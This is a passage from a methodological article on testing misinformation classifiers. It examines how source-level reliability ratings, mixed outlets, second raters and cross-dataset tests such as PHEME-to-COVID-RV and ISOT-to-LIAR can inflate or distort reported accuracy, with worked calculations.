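NewsGuard's scale has the opposite problem, because a site can fail the criterion on publishing false content and still score the 60 points needed to count as reliable.

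Ad Fontes Media's *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021) describes how the company scores individual articles from 0 to 64 and combines them into a weighted score for the outlet. If all articles are weighted equally, an outlet with 20 articles that all score 32 gets the same overall score as one with ten articles at 52 and ten at 12. A classifier could usefully sort the second outlet's stories but would find little difference among the first outlet's.

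### What researchers do with the middle category

Researchers who want two classes can exclude mixed outlets, merge them with the reliable outlets, or merge them with the unreliable ones. Silva and colleagues excluded them, as did Horne and colleagues, who chose outlets from the two ends of the ratings.

Verhoeven and colleagues put most sources of mixed reliability in the reliable class, since their unreliable class holds only questionable, conspiracy and satire publishers. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, a 2024 study, also grouped mixed sources with reliable ones. It counted sites with a NewsGuard score of 60 or more as reliable, then checked its results with MBFC's ratings, counting only "low" and "very low" sites as unreliable.

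Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, counted some outlets of mixed reliability as unreliable and left out others. They simulated the algorithm that recommends posts on X, formerly Twitter, to find out how it spreads links to low-credibility sites. Their low-credibility list includes outlets that MBFC calls questionable or conspiratorial and rates from "very low" to "mixed" for factual reporting. Their high-credibility list is a hand-picked set of mainstream outlets. Mixed outlets on neither list have no label.

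These choices can greatly change a study's findings. Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (*Higher Ground?*, 2020) paired each of five lists of fake news sites with each of three lists of mainstream ones and applied all 15 pairs to the same tweets about the 2016 US presidential election. The share of tweets linking to fake news sites ranged from under 3% to over 40%. When they stopped counting mixed sites as fake, the share ranged from 1.3% to 20.1%.

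Bozarth and colleagues describe this second calculation as discarding the mixed sites, but their formula removes those sites only from the count of fake news and keeps them in the total. This is equivalent to merging them with the mainstream sites. If 40 of 100 tweets link to listed fake news sites and 20 of those 40 link to mixed ones, their formula gives 20 / 100 = 20%. Leaving the mixed sites out of both counts gives 20 / 80 = 25%. A paper should therefore state how it treats mixed sites in both the classes and the totals.

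### Why keeping only the extremes makes the task easier

Outlets at opposite ends of a rating scale differ in more than reliability. In the combined ratings that Lin and colleagues calculated, the news agency Reuters scores 1.00 and the alternative health site Natural News scores 0.00. Their subjects, wording and sourcing have little in common, so a classifier can separate them without judging any particular claim. Fox News scores 0.53 and MSNBC 0.59, and both cover US politics for a mass audience. A classifier that easily separates Reuters from Natural News may be no help in judging a story from Fox News or MSNBC.

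The missing outlets also make up much of what people read. MBFC lists about twice as many mixed outlets as "low" and "very low" ones combined. Bozarth and colleagues found that mixed sites in the 2016 tweets averaged between 700 and 2,400 shares each, depending on the list. That was four to five times the average across all categories on the same list, and more than mainstream sites received.

Suppose that a classifier is right about 95% of articles from outlets at the extremes and 60% of articles from mixed outlets, and that mixed outlets supply 40% of the articles on a platform. Its accuracy in use would be

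0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 81%,

but a test on the extremes would report 95%.

Verhoeven and colleagues found some evidence that publishers are harder to classify when their factuality ratings are closer to those of the other class. Their classifier's accuracy increased with factuality rating among publishers labelled reliable and decreased slightly with it among those labelled unreliable.

In a further experiment, they trained the classifier 15 times on articles from 2021, leaving each publisher out of five of the runs. They compared the classifier's confidence in each publisher's label with and without that publisher in the training data. For most publishers, leaving them out made little difference. Confidence fell significantly mostly for large reliable publishers, including the *Sun* and the *Daily Mirror*, two British tabloids that MBFC considers generally reliable but sensationalist.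 The classifier apparently had to see these papers in training to learn that their style went with a "reliable" label. But confidence fell similarly for the BBC and CBS News, so sensationalism can't be the whole explanation.

### An outlet with 200 false stories in 1,000

A hypothetical outlet has published 1,000 articles, 200 of them false, and a rater has labelled the outlet unreliable. One classifier detects the outlet's house style and flags all 1,000 articles. Another assesses each article separately and flags 150 of the false ones and 50 of the accurate ones.

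| | Recognises the outlet | Judges each story |
|---|---|---|
| Articles flagged | 1,000 | 200 |
| Accuracy against the source label | 100% | 20% |
| Accuracy against article labels | 20% | 90% |
| Precision against article labels | 20% | 75% |
| Recall against article labels | 100% | 75% |

A developer with only source labels would choose the first classifier. In use, it would suppress 800 accurate articles to catch 200 false ones. The second would suppress 50 accurate articles and miss 50 false ones, but the source-level test would count all 800 articles it left unflagged as errors, even though 750 of them were accurate.

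The first classifier also can't rank the outlet's stories. If it gives every article the same score, a fact-checker with time for 100 articles will find about 20 false ones, the same as by picking at random.

If the rater had instead labelled the outlet reliable, a classifier that recognised the outlet would flag none of its articles. It would again score 100% against the source label but miss all 200 false articles.

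Four checks can show whether a classifier behaves like this. Two use ratings the tester already has, and the other two require hand-labelled articles and a second rater.

### Changing the treatment and plotting the scores

The easiest check is to run the evaluation three times, with the mixed outlets left out, merged with the reliable class, and merged with the unreliable class. No test outlet should appear in the training data in any version. Suppose the test set has the same number of articles from each of 50 reliable, 30 mixed and 20 unreliable outlets, and the classifier flags 5% of the articles from reliable outlets, 15% from mixed ones and 90% from unreliable ones.

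| Treatment of mixed outlets | Share labelled unreliable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 29% | 94% |
| Merged with reliable | 20% | 91% |
| Merged with unreliable | 50% | 70% |

The classifier's predictions are the same in all three rows. Accuracy falls sharply in the last row because the classifier treats most articles from mixed outlets like articles from reliable ones, but the fall does not show whether it is right to do so. The share of articles labelled unreliable also changes between rows, so the tester should report the Matthews correlation coefficient or AUC alongside accuracy and F1.

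The tester should then retrain the classifier under each treatment, since the choice of treatment affects training as well as testing. Verhoeven and colleagues tried only one way of turning MBFC's ratings into two classes, and recommend that later studies compare several.

Plotting the classifier's average score for each unseen outlet against the outlet's full rating, such as NewsGuard's 0 to 100, gives more detail than three scores. A classifier that has learned something about reliability in general should give steadily higher "unreliable" scores as the ratings get worse. A sudden jump near the training threshold suggests that it has learned to separate two groups of outlets and gives little information about those in between. A rank correlation can summarise the plot, but the tester should calculate it separately for the middle of the scale, for example from 40 to 80, because the correlation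 across the whole scale can be high even if the order in the middle is random.

If a classifier gives nearly all the articles from a mixed outlet almost the same score, it is probably responding to the outlet. A wide spread of scores is more encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the classifier can tell true stories from false ones, because the spread could come from differences between sport, opinion and politics.

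### Labelling stories by hand

Answering that question requires article-level labels. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from misinfo-general, chosen to cover the different publisher classes and political leanings. They judged 30 (19%) likely or almost certain to be non-credible. Of these, 26 came from publishers that MBFC lists as questionable or conspiratorial, mostly questionable. The other four came from publishers that the dataset labels reliable but MBFC rates as mixed or lower for factual reporting.

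The result supports the assumption behind source labels that non-credible articles are more common at unreliable outlets. It also suggests that many of the labels are wrong for individual articles. For example, if half of the 157 articles had come from questionable and conspiratorial publishers, only about a third of that half would have been non-credible. The four articles from nominally reliable publishers show why merging the middle class with the reliable class is a problem, since training would have treated them as examples of good reporting.

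The researchers deliberately spread the sample across classes, so the 19% doesn't estimate the share of non-credible articles in the whole collection. They judged whether each article, read on its own, broke common journalistic norms, but didn't fact-check each claim, so a calmly written false story could pass. They also mention Climate Etc, a site whose neutral, objectively written articles promote climate change denial.

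Even so, the check affects how to interpret the classifier's errors. The classifier's typical accuracy was about 46% for questionable publishers on the left and in the centre and 31% for those on the right. It therefore labelled most of their articles reliable, and some of those labels may have been correct.

To test a classifier on mixed outlets, the tester needs a larger sample from each outlet:

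1. Choose at least ten mixed outlets, including some that the classifier has not seen in training.
2. Draw about 100 articles at random from each one.
3. Remove the outlet's name, its rating and the classifier's score before anyone reads the articles.
4. Have two people check the main claims of each article independently, and a third settle disagreements.
5. Use the labels "accurate", "false" and "unverifiable", and report how many articles fall under each.
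6. Record the topic, and whether the outlet wrote the article or reprinted it.

The "unverifiable" label will probably be common. Verhoeven and colleagues had a language model rate articles from misinfo-general for subjectivity, and about 73% fell in the middle of the scale or towards its subjective end. Requiring readers to label opinion pieces "accurate" or "false" would make the labels depend on the readers' politics.

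The tester can then calculate an AUC within each outlet. Take every possible pair of one false and one accurate story from the same outlet s:

AUC_s = (pairs in which the false story scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A value of 0.5 means that the classifier can't rank the outlet's stories, however well it recognises the outlet. The classifier in the 1,000-article example would get exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

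A single AUC for all the outlets together would hide the classifier's failure to separate true from false stories within an outlet. Suppose the tester adds a reliable outlet with 1,000 articles, ten of them false, and the classifier gives every article from the original outlet a score of 0.9 and every article from the new one 0.1. The combined AUC is 0.75, even though the AUC within each outlet is 0.5. The combined AUC is higher only because the classifier gives higher scores to the outlet that publishes more false stories.

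An AUC from one outlet is imprecise. For a classifier with no ability to rank the stories, the standard error is roughly

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)),

where m is the number of false stories and n the number of accurate ones. With 20 false and 80 accurate stories this is 0.07, so values between about 0.36 and 0.64 could easily be due to chance. Averaging over ten outlets of this kind narrows the range to between 0.455 and 0.545. If only five of the 100 stories are false, the standard error for one outlet rises to 0.13, and the tester has to label more articles. Choosing extra articles that the classifier has flagged would find false ones faster, but it would distort the AUC unless the tester gave those articles less weight.

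A classifier can score well within an outlet without assessing any claim. Lin and colleagues point out that low-quality sites often reprint stories from sources such as the Associated Press, so a classifier could rank an outlet's stories quite well by recognising agency copy. It could also rely on subject matter. Almost all the non-credible articles that Verhoeven and colleagues found at conspiratorial publishers were about the specific topics for which MBFC discredits those publishers. If an outlet is wrong mainly about vaccines, a classifier that flags every vaccine story will do well there. The tester can check for both problems by recalculating the AUC without reprinted articles and, where there are enough stories, within a single topic.

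### Repeating the test with a second rater

Published evidence on whether raters agree appears contradictory. Bozarth and colleagues found that about half of the sites on their five fake news lists appeared on only one list, while 5.7% appeared on all five. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 web domains and concluded that experts generally agree. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.32 to 0.86.

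The difference is partly due to method. A site may be missing from a list because its compilers judged it reliable or because they never looked at it. Bozarth and colleagues found that popular sites were generally more likely to appear on the lists, which fits the idea that compilers never looked at some of the missing sites. Lin and colleagues compared two raters only on domains that both had rated. Their correlations also measure how similarly raters order outlets across the whole scale, and two raters can agree on the overall order while disagreeing about outlets in the middle. The table gives some of their examples, scored from 0 (lowest quality) to 1 (highest).

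| Outlet | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Raw Story | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

With a threshold of 0.60, all three raters classed the *New York Times* as reliable and Breitbart as unreliable, but they disagreed on Common Dreams and Fox News. At the same threshold, 80% of the fact-checkers' domains fall in the unreliable class, compared with only 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media. Part of that gap comes from the choice of outlets, since the fact-checkers rated 60 mostly low-quality domains and Ad Fontes Media rated 283 mostly high-quality ones.

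A tester should compare raters on the same outlets, because otherwise switching raters would change the articles as well as the labels. NELA-GT-2018 is convenient for this because Nørregaard and colleagues collected ratings from eight assessment sites. Bozarth and Budak report that MBFC covers 130 of the dataset's 194 outlets. They used only MBFC's labels but recommended that later evaluations use several sets of labels.

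The tester trains the classifier on the first rater's labels, tests it on unseen outlets that both raters cover, and scores its predictions against each rater's labels. The tester should also report results separately for the outlets on which the raters disagree. If the predictions for those outlets usually match the first rater's labels, the classifier has probably learned that rater's standards, or some feature of the outlets that goes with them. If it scores equally well against both raters, the result depends less on whose ratings the developer chose. This comparison doesn't measure accuracy on individual stories, because both sets of labels apply to whole outlets.

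The second rater should work independently of the first. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* improve coverage by combining existing ratings into one score for each of 24,000 domains, but a combined score may include the ratings that the developer trained on. The scored domains may also include sites that don't publish news. Science Feedback gave the highest possible score to 892 university domains from an academic ranking, and including those would make a test too easy. Li and Gao's low-credibility list, Iffy+, draws partly on MBFC's categories, so it would be a weak check on a classifier trained with MBFC labels.

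Some findings depend less on the rater than others. Bozarth and colleagues found that the share of fake news rose during the general election campaign under all 15 combinations of lists. Whichever lists they used, fake news sites also gave more of their coverage to Hillary Clinton's emails than mainstream sites did. But the estimated effect of a campaign scandal on the share of fake news was positive with one list of fake news sites and negative with another. This suggests that a ranking of several classifiers might change less than any one classifier's score when the rater changes, though a tester would have to confirm that for the classifiers in question.

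### Outlets whose rating or ownership changes

An outlet near a threshold can change class even if the accuracy of its stories stays the same. According to NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings*, nearly a quarter of the sites it has rated changed their practices to get a higher score. Such a change can be as simple as disclosing who owns the site. For a site on 57 points, passing one more criterion could change the label on all its stories in a dataset from "unreliable" to "reliable".

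*Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) found that the ratings have been relatively stable since 2022, particularly for the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. In Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*, Jana Lasser, a member of the team, says that the measured share of untrustworthy news can vary widely, particularly when researchers reduce the score to two classes. She recommends using the continuous score where possible.

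Ratings can also change because the rater changes its practices. Media Bias/Fact Check has used a new method since January 2025 for every outlet it reviews or re-reviews, so its database can contain ratings from both the old and new methods. One list in *Higher Ground?*, compiled by the news site the Daily Dot, shrank from 98 sites in late 2016 to 25 in mid-2017 and later grew to 175, with no explanation. The other lists whose history Bozarth and colleagues could follow had few or no removals.

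An outlet's stories can change when it changes owners. In their 15-run experiment, Verhoeven and colleagues found a few small publishers for which the classifier became less confident in the label after training on their articles. Two of them, Viral News Network and Infinite Unknown, had changed owners while the articles were being collected. If an outlet's articles from before and after a sale look like the work of two publishers, giving them all one label will make that label harder for the classifier to learn.

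For each outlet, the tester should save the rating and its date, and check whether the owner changed during the period the dataset covers. An outlet that was sold can be treated as two sources, before and after the sale, each with its own rating. If the rater never assessed the outlet under its earlier owner, the articles from that time have no valid source label, and the tester should leave them out. If an outlet's rating crossed a threshold without a change of owner, the tester can run the evaluation with both labels and report the difference.

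### Rating an outlet from its stories

Some researchers avoid copying an outlet's label to its stories by assessing the stories first and using the results to rate the outlet. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) took this approach in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* They collected 25,141 articles from 300 outlets, with 100 outlets in each of MBFC's low, medium and high credibility classes.

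Llama 3.3, a large language model, judged each article without being given the name of the outlet. It compared the claims with evidence from Google searches and labelled the article factual, mixed or misleading. It also looked for propaganda, political bias and deceptive headlines. Each article then received a weight of

1 / (year of the outlet's latest article − year of this article + 1),

so an article from the latest year counted fully and one from the year before counted half. The researchers added up the weights for each kind of verdict, converted them to shares, and used a decision tree to predict the outlet's class.

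Accuracy was 88.4% with the weights and 83.4% without them, but the weights may not account for the whole gain. In a related test of factuality, the unweighted version used raw article counts and the weighted version used shares. If the two versions differed in the same way here, some of the improvement could come from converting counts to shares. A fair comparison would use shares in both versions.

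The weights also make an outlet's rating depend heavily on a few recent stories. The site act.tv had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The recent one received 71% of the total weight, and the language model wrongly classified it as factual, which raised the site's predicted credibility from medium to high. Fox News had only one article in the dataset, which was accurate and neutral, so the system rated the outlet as highly credible, whereas MBFC rates it low. Among the errors the researchers analysed, every misclassified outlet had fewer than eight articles.

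On 60 outlets whose articles were newer than Llama 3.3, the system reached 92% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for GPT-5.5 answering from its training data. This is good evidence that articles contain enough information to rate an unfamiliar outlet. It doesn't directly show that the system can identify the false stories at an outlet that also publishes true ones, because the final test used MBFC's rating of the whole outlet.

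A tester could use article verdicts like these to find likely false stories at mixed outlets, and then have people confirm them. The factuality verdicts had a correlation of 0.89 with the majority view of three human annotators. The Google searches may return fact-checks written long after a story appeared, which is useful for labelling a test set but would be leakage in a classifier meant to judge stories as they are published.

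### When source-level labels are good enough

Besides being cheap, source-level labels cover many sources and are available for new posts. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* cover more than 35,000 sources. Li and Gao argue that when a platform first decides whether to recommend a post, nobody has checked its claims, but the site it links to already has a rating. Verhoeven and colleagues add that source labels bring in opinion pieces, which fact-checkers tend to leave out, so the test data look more like ordinary news.

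Source ratings have narrower coverage on social media. Li and Gao could label only 2.2% of some 40 million posts about the 2024 US election, largely because about nine in ten posts contained no link. They repeated their analysis in 46 variations, always with the same rater, so how the choice of rater affected their results is unknown.

The main objection to source labels is that a classifier learns from their errors. These errors follow the outlet, so the classifier can't average them out as it largely could with random errors, given enough articles. All 800 accurate stories in the worked example have the same wrong label and the same house style, so adding more of them strengthens the connection between that style and the label. The classifier then scores higher on a test with source labels because it has learned this connection.

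The right labels for testing a classifier depend on how its verdicts will be used. A platform that reduces the reach of whole websites needs predictions about websites, so source labels are appropriate. The platform can look up the rating of any site that already has one, so the test should use only outlets absent from training. A platform that attaches warnings to individual stories needs article-level labels, especially for outlets that publish both true and false stories, where a warning on every story would usually be wrong.

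Verhoeven and colleagues suggest using both kinds of label, training first on a large collection with source labels and then on a smaller one with article labels. Comparing the AUC within mixed outlets before and after the second stage would show whether training on article labels had improved the classifier's ability to tell an outlet's false stories from its accurate ones.

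## Testing on a second dataset

All the checks described so far can use a single collection of news. Even when the test items have new dates, events or outlets, the same researchers gathered and labelled them, so a classifier can still use any shortcut that arose from their methods. A cross-dataset test removes most of these shortcuts by training the classifier on one dataset and scoring it on another that different people built.

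The drawback of using a second dataset is that many things change at once. For example, a classifier trained on ISOT and tested on LIAR goes from articles that average 415 words to single statements from a mostly earlier period. The labels also change, from ones that depend on the publisher to verdicts on the claim itself. Other pairs of datasets differ in topic, platform and the prevalence of false news. Any of these differences could explain why a classifier fails on the second dataset, so much of the procedure is meant to rule some of them out.

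### Running the test

1. Write down what each label means in both datasets, and keep only the classes that mean the same thing.
2. Read about 20 items from each class to check that the labels are the right way round.
3. Remove items that appear in both datasets and, where possible, outlets that do.
4. Record the number of items, dates, main topics and typical length for each class in each dataset.
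5. Train and test a classifier within each dataset, using the strictest split the dataset allows.
6. Freeze the first classifier completely, including its cleaning rules, vocabulary, weights and threshold.
7. Score it once on the second dataset, then repeat the test in the other direction.
8. Compare the results with programs that always give the same answer, and count how often the classifier gives each label.

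Aligning the labels is difficult because two datasets can use the same word for different things. In their 2022 study of generalisability, Kochkina and colleagues describe a mix-up in earlier work by Ni, Li and Kao, who compared several rumour datasets. Ni and colleagues used labels that separate rumours from other posts for PHEME, but labels that separate true rumours from false ones for Twitter15 and Twitter16. A classifier trained on the first task would not be expected to do well on the second, so a low score would not measure generalisation.

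Overlap is easy to miss because datasets circulate under several names and some contain parts of others. Hoy and Koulouri (2022), in *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, note that ISOT is also on Kaggle as "Fake and Real News". They suspect that a large combined corpus in an earlier study contained part of ISOT, since classifiers trained on it lost only about 15% when tested on ISOT. A check for overlap should cover near-copies as well as identical text, because each team may have cleaned the articles differently.

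The comparison in the last step should include a program that always gives the most common answer in the test set. If the most common answer in the training set is different, a program that always gives that answer may be a much weaker baseline.

### How hard is the second dataset?

A classifier may score lower on a second dataset simply because that dataset is harder. Bozarth and Budak trained a text classifier separately on two datasets, and it scored an AUC of 0.96 on NELA-GT-2018 but 0.78 on Election-2016. They used the same rater's labels for both, so neither a failure to transfer nor a change of rater explains the gap.

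The tester can allow for this by using the score of a classifier trained on the second dataset as a reference. Suppose that the version trained on NELA-GT had scored 0.70 on Election-2016. The gap would then have two parts:

0.96 − 0.70 = (0.96 − 0.78) + (0.78 − 0.70) = 0.18 + 0.08.

The first part, 0.18, reflects the harder dataset, and only the remaining 0.08 reflects training on different data. If the classifier trained on Election-2016 benefits from shortcuts in that dataset, the reference score of 0.78 is too high and the 0.08 is too large. Both reference scores should therefore come from a strict split.

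### Five rumour models on PHEME and Twitter15

Kochkina and colleagues tested five published models that classify Twitter conversations as true rumours, false rumours, unverified rumours or non-rumours. BERT reads only the first post. The branchLSTM model reads each chain of replies in order, TD-RvNN follows the reply tree from the top down, and BiGCN is a graph network that passes information both up and down the tree. SAVED is designed to separate what a post is about from how its author wrote it. The researchers ran each model once in each condition with its original settings.

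The table gives accuracy and macro-F1 in percent. The scores within PHEME come from leave-one-event-out testing, and those within Twitter15 from a random split.

| Model | Within Twitter15 | Within PHEME | Twitter15 to PHEME | PHEME to Twitter15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| branchLSTM | 59.1 / 59.7 | 61.0 / 29.9 | 25.1 / 24.4 | 30.0 / 20.6 |
| TD-RvNN | 70.7 / 72.3 | 55.5 / 29.7 | 18.0 / 20.1 | 34.5 / 27.0 |
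| BiGCN | 88.6 / 86.0 | 55.5 / 31.4 | 17.9 / 19.4 | 40.0 / 37.6 |
| SAVED | 66.7 / 66.1 | 46.8 / 29.8 | 15.2 / 16.7 | 34.1 / 30.7 |
| BERT | 86.7 / 86.5 | 62.8 / 33.6 | 15.2 / 15.7 | 37.7 / 32.7 |

BiGCN's accuracy fell from 88.6% within Twitter15 to 17.9% on PHEME. Choosing among the four labels at random would have scored 25%, and always answering "non-rumour" would have scored 63%. PHEME contains all four classes, so the low score was not caused by the model predicting a class missing from the dataset.

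Most of its errors were on non-rumours. An accuracy of 17.9% on PHEME's 6,425 threads is about 1,150 correct answers, so even if all of those were non-rumours, the model mislabelled at least 71% of the 4,023 non-rumour threads. One likely reason is that the class differs between the datasets. PHEME's non-rumours discuss the same breaking events as its rumours, whereas Pelrine and colleagues found that the date of a post is almost enough to identify a non-rumour in Twitter15.

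PHEME being harder explains most of BiGCN's loss in macro-F1 but less than half of its loss in accuracy. Macro-F1 fell by 67 points, from 86.0% to 19.4%, but a BiGCN trained on PHEME reached only 31.4%, so the harder test accounts for 55 of the 67 points. For accuracy, it accounts for 33 of the 71 points lost. The two measures differ because most PHEME threads are non-rumours. A model trained on PHEME learns to favour that label, which raises its accuracy much more than its macro-F1.

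The ranking of the models also changed. BranchLSTM was the least accurate within Twitter15 but the most accurate on PHEME, while BERT fell from second place to joint last. Kochkina and colleagues conclude that a ranking from one dataset can be unreliable on another. The conclusion is sensible, but this is weak evidence for it. The best score on PHEME, 25.1%, is no better than guessing, and each of the five models was run only once, so their order may be partly due to chance. In the other direction, BiGCN and BERT remained the two best.

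Models trained on PHEME did somewhat better than guessing on Twitter15. BiGCN's macro-F1 rose from 31.4% within PHEME to 37.6% on Twitter15. Twitter15's balanced classes make a high macro-F1 easier to reach, but the result also supports the researchers' view that leave-one-event-out testing had given a more realistic score.

### Rumours about COVID-19

Kochkina and colleagues built COVID-RV to test the models on much later rumours. They began with 62 false claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that 5G causes the disease, and searched about 424,000 English tweets from 2020 for posts about them. Annotators then judged whether each post was relevant and whether it agreed with the claim. The dataset has 775 conversations, 481 false and 294 true.

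A conversation is "false" if its first tweet agrees with the misconception and "true" if it disagrees. The "true" conversations therefore begin with someone correcting a falsehood, whereas a true rumour in PHEME is a report that journalists later confirmed. A classifier that has learned to recognise confirmed reports may not recognise corrections, even if it generalises well in other respects. These conversations are also longer, with a median of 53 tweets compared with 10 in PHEME and 17 in Twitter15.

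The researchers added versions of BERT and SAVED that had also learned from unlabelled tweets about COVID-19. They trained these seven models on six combinations of the older datasets, which gave 42 results. Accuracy on COVID-RV ranged from 0% to 46.1%. No result beat the macro-F1 of 28.5% from always answering "true", the most common class in the training data. One model matched it by giving that answer every time.

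"False" is the most common label in COVID-RV itself. A classifier that always predicted it would score about 60% in accuracy and 38% in macro-F1, so on accuracy the models did even worse than they appear to in the published comparison.

On macro-F1, however, the published comparison is too harsh on the models. They could also predict "unverified" and, in most versions, "non-rumour", but COVID-RV has neither class. If a model predicts either one, that class counts as an F1 of zero in its average, while the baseline's average covers only two classes. The COVID-aware version of SAVED, trained on Twitter15, had an F1 of 34% for true conversations and 52% for false ones. Its published macro-F1 is 21.5%, but averaging only the two classes in COVID-RV gives 43%. When macro-F1 is recalculated this way, ten of the 42 results beat the 28.5% baseline, though only two clearly beat always predicting "false".

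The missing classes also lowered accuracy, since every answer of "unverified" or "non-rumour" was wrong. Published precision and recall show how often a model gave each label:

share of items given a label = recall × share of items in that class / precision.

By this calculation, BiGCN trained on Twitter15 labeled about 4% of the conversations "true" (0.05 × 0.40 / 0.48) and about 22% "false" (0.18 × 0.60 / 0.50). It gave the other 74% or so one of the two missing labels. About half of its "true" and "false" labels were correct.

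Kochkina and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by retraining four of the models with only the labels "true" and "false". The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of BERT trained on Twitter15 with and without the extra classes.

| Classes in training | Within Twitter15 | On COVID-RV | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 86.7 | 8.8 | 77.9 |
| Two | 92.7 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Removing the extra classes narrowed the gap by 30 points, or a little over a third. BERT still dropped 48 points, from near-perfect accuracy to below that of a coin toss. Across all four models and five training sets, the best accuracy was 60.6%, about the same as always answering "false", and the best macro-F1 was 52.0%, compared with about 49% for a coin toss. The extra classes explain why some scores were close to zero, but the models could not separate true from false conversations even without those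 classes.

Adding three COVID-RV conversations about each claim to the training data raised BERT's accuracy from 3% to 60%. But the model labelled nearly everything false, correctly identifying 98% of the false conversations and only 16% of the true ones. Most of the gain came from learning which classes exist in COVID-RV and which is more common. The training data also included labelled posts about every claim in the test, so this version no longer tests the model on new rumours.

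### From ISOT articles to LIAR statements

Verma trained three classifiers on all 38,826 cleaned ISOT articles and tested them on 1,267 statements from LIAR. With LIAR's grades split in the usual place, 43.6% of the statements counted as fake. AUC was 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the linear classifier that had done best on ISOT, and 0.57 for DistilBERT. On a random split of ISOT, all three had scored above 0.99.

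With this many statements, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.016, so DistilBERT's score is probably better than chance but still too low to be useful. None of the three matched the 56.4% accuracy of always answering "real". The best linear classifier labelled about two thirds of the statements fake, and 53% of those were real.

LIAR is in some ways an unfair test of these classifiers. They learned from whole articles but were tested on single sentences, mostly by politicians. Even a classifier trained on LIAR might judge these sentences poorly. Verma compares his classifiers with a majority-class baseline but not with a classifier trained on LIAR, so his results don't show how much of the loss in performance is due to LIAR being harder to classify. He acknowledges that the test changes the source and the length of the text at the same time.

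Two other results suggest that length is not the main problem. Within ISOT, a classifier that Verma trained on headlines alone had an F1 of 0.93, so a short text is enough when it carries the publisher's style. ISOT-trained classifiers also fail on full articles from other datasets. In *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) trained BERT separately on four article datasets. The table gives macro-F1, and "Kaggle" is a competition dataset of mostly political news.

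| Trained on | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on FakeNewsNet | Tested on ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 |
| NELA-GT-2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |

The ISOT-trained model scored 0.224 on FakeNewsNet, where a program that called every article fake would score 0.198. It had probably learned to label as fake anything that did not read like a Reuters report. The change of topic may also have lowered the score, since FakeNewsNet is mostly entertainment news. But a model trained on NELA-GT-2019, which is mostly political news, reached 0.600 on FakeNewsNet.

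Models trained on other datasets often did well on ISOT, but this may be because the task is too easy. A classifier can do well on it by distinguishing news agency reports from articles on partisan websites, so ISOT is a poor choice of second dataset. Failure on LIAR is also hard to interpret, since that task may be too hard.

Kishi and colleagues also found that testing on only one dataset can lead developers to leave out training data that would improve results on other datasets. Adding articles from NELA-GT-2019 with their source-level labels lowered macro-F1 on the original dataset by 0.7 points on average, but raised it on other datasets by 27 points.

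### Four datasets about the same election

If a change of topic or period caused most of the loss, classifiers should do better on a second dataset about the same events. Hoy and Koulouri tested this with four datasets of political news, three of which clearly centred on the 2016 US presidential election. They combined five kinds of features, from word counts to BERT's representations, with six learning algorithms. They trained each classifier on one dataset and applied it unchanged to the other three.

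Average accuracy on other datasets fell from 95% to 52% for classifiers trained on ISOT, and from 86% to 52% for those trained on a Kaggle dataset called Fake or Real. For those trained on the Kaggle competition dataset, it fell from 90% to 36%. Classifiers trained on the fourth dataset, a version of FakeNewsNet with 422 articles, averaged 54% both on that dataset and on others. Classifiers that used features of style and grammar gave more consistent results than those that used words, but they did not generalise well either.

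These averages probably overstate the failure. Each of the first three includes a test on the small FakeNewsNet set, where even classifiers trained on that set barely beat guessing, so a score near 50% there is weak evidence about transfer.

The 36% also looks suspicious. With two classes of about equal size, a classifier that has learned nothing useful should score about 50%, and a much lower score means its answers tend to be the opposite of the labels. Hoy and Koulouri list the words that most influenced a classifier trained on each dataset. "Hillary", "2016" and "October" pointed to real news in the competition data but to fake news in Fake or Real. "Mr" and "Ms" were among the signs of fake news in the competition data, although they are more typical of a traditional newspaper.

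The simplest explanation is that the labels in one dataset were reversed. If so, the classifiers trained on the competition data were correct about 64% of the time on the other datasets. The averages for the other classifiers would change too, because each includes a test on the competition data. Reading a few articles from each class before training would have shown whether the labels were reversed.

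Kishi and colleagues used the same competition dataset. Their BERT model, trained on the official training articles, scored only 0.631 on the official test articles. They suggest that the score was low because the fixed split reduced leakage. Wrong labels in the test file would also lower the score, so the results in the Kaggle column should be read with caution.

Even with these corrections, accuracy probably still drops substantially on a second dataset. *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection* (2025) cites similar results from Alnabhan and Branco, whose deep learning models were about 99% accurate on held-out articles but lost around 30% on several other datasets.

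### When fake articles are longer than real ones

A classifier can score well by measuring article length if one class in the dataset is much longer than the other. *When Benchmarks Mislead* describes a likely case in Urdu news. In the Ax-to-Grind dataset, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. In a second dataset, Notri-Fact, both classes average between 160 and 170 words.

XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, had a macro-F1 of 0.929 when trained and tested on Ax-to-Grind. On Notri-Fact, the same model labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles (99.7%) fake, although only about half were. The study's explanation is that the model had learned to treat long articles as fake, and every article in Notri-Fact is long by Ax-to-Grind's standards. A model trained on Notri-Fact scored 0.771 on Ax-to-Grind.

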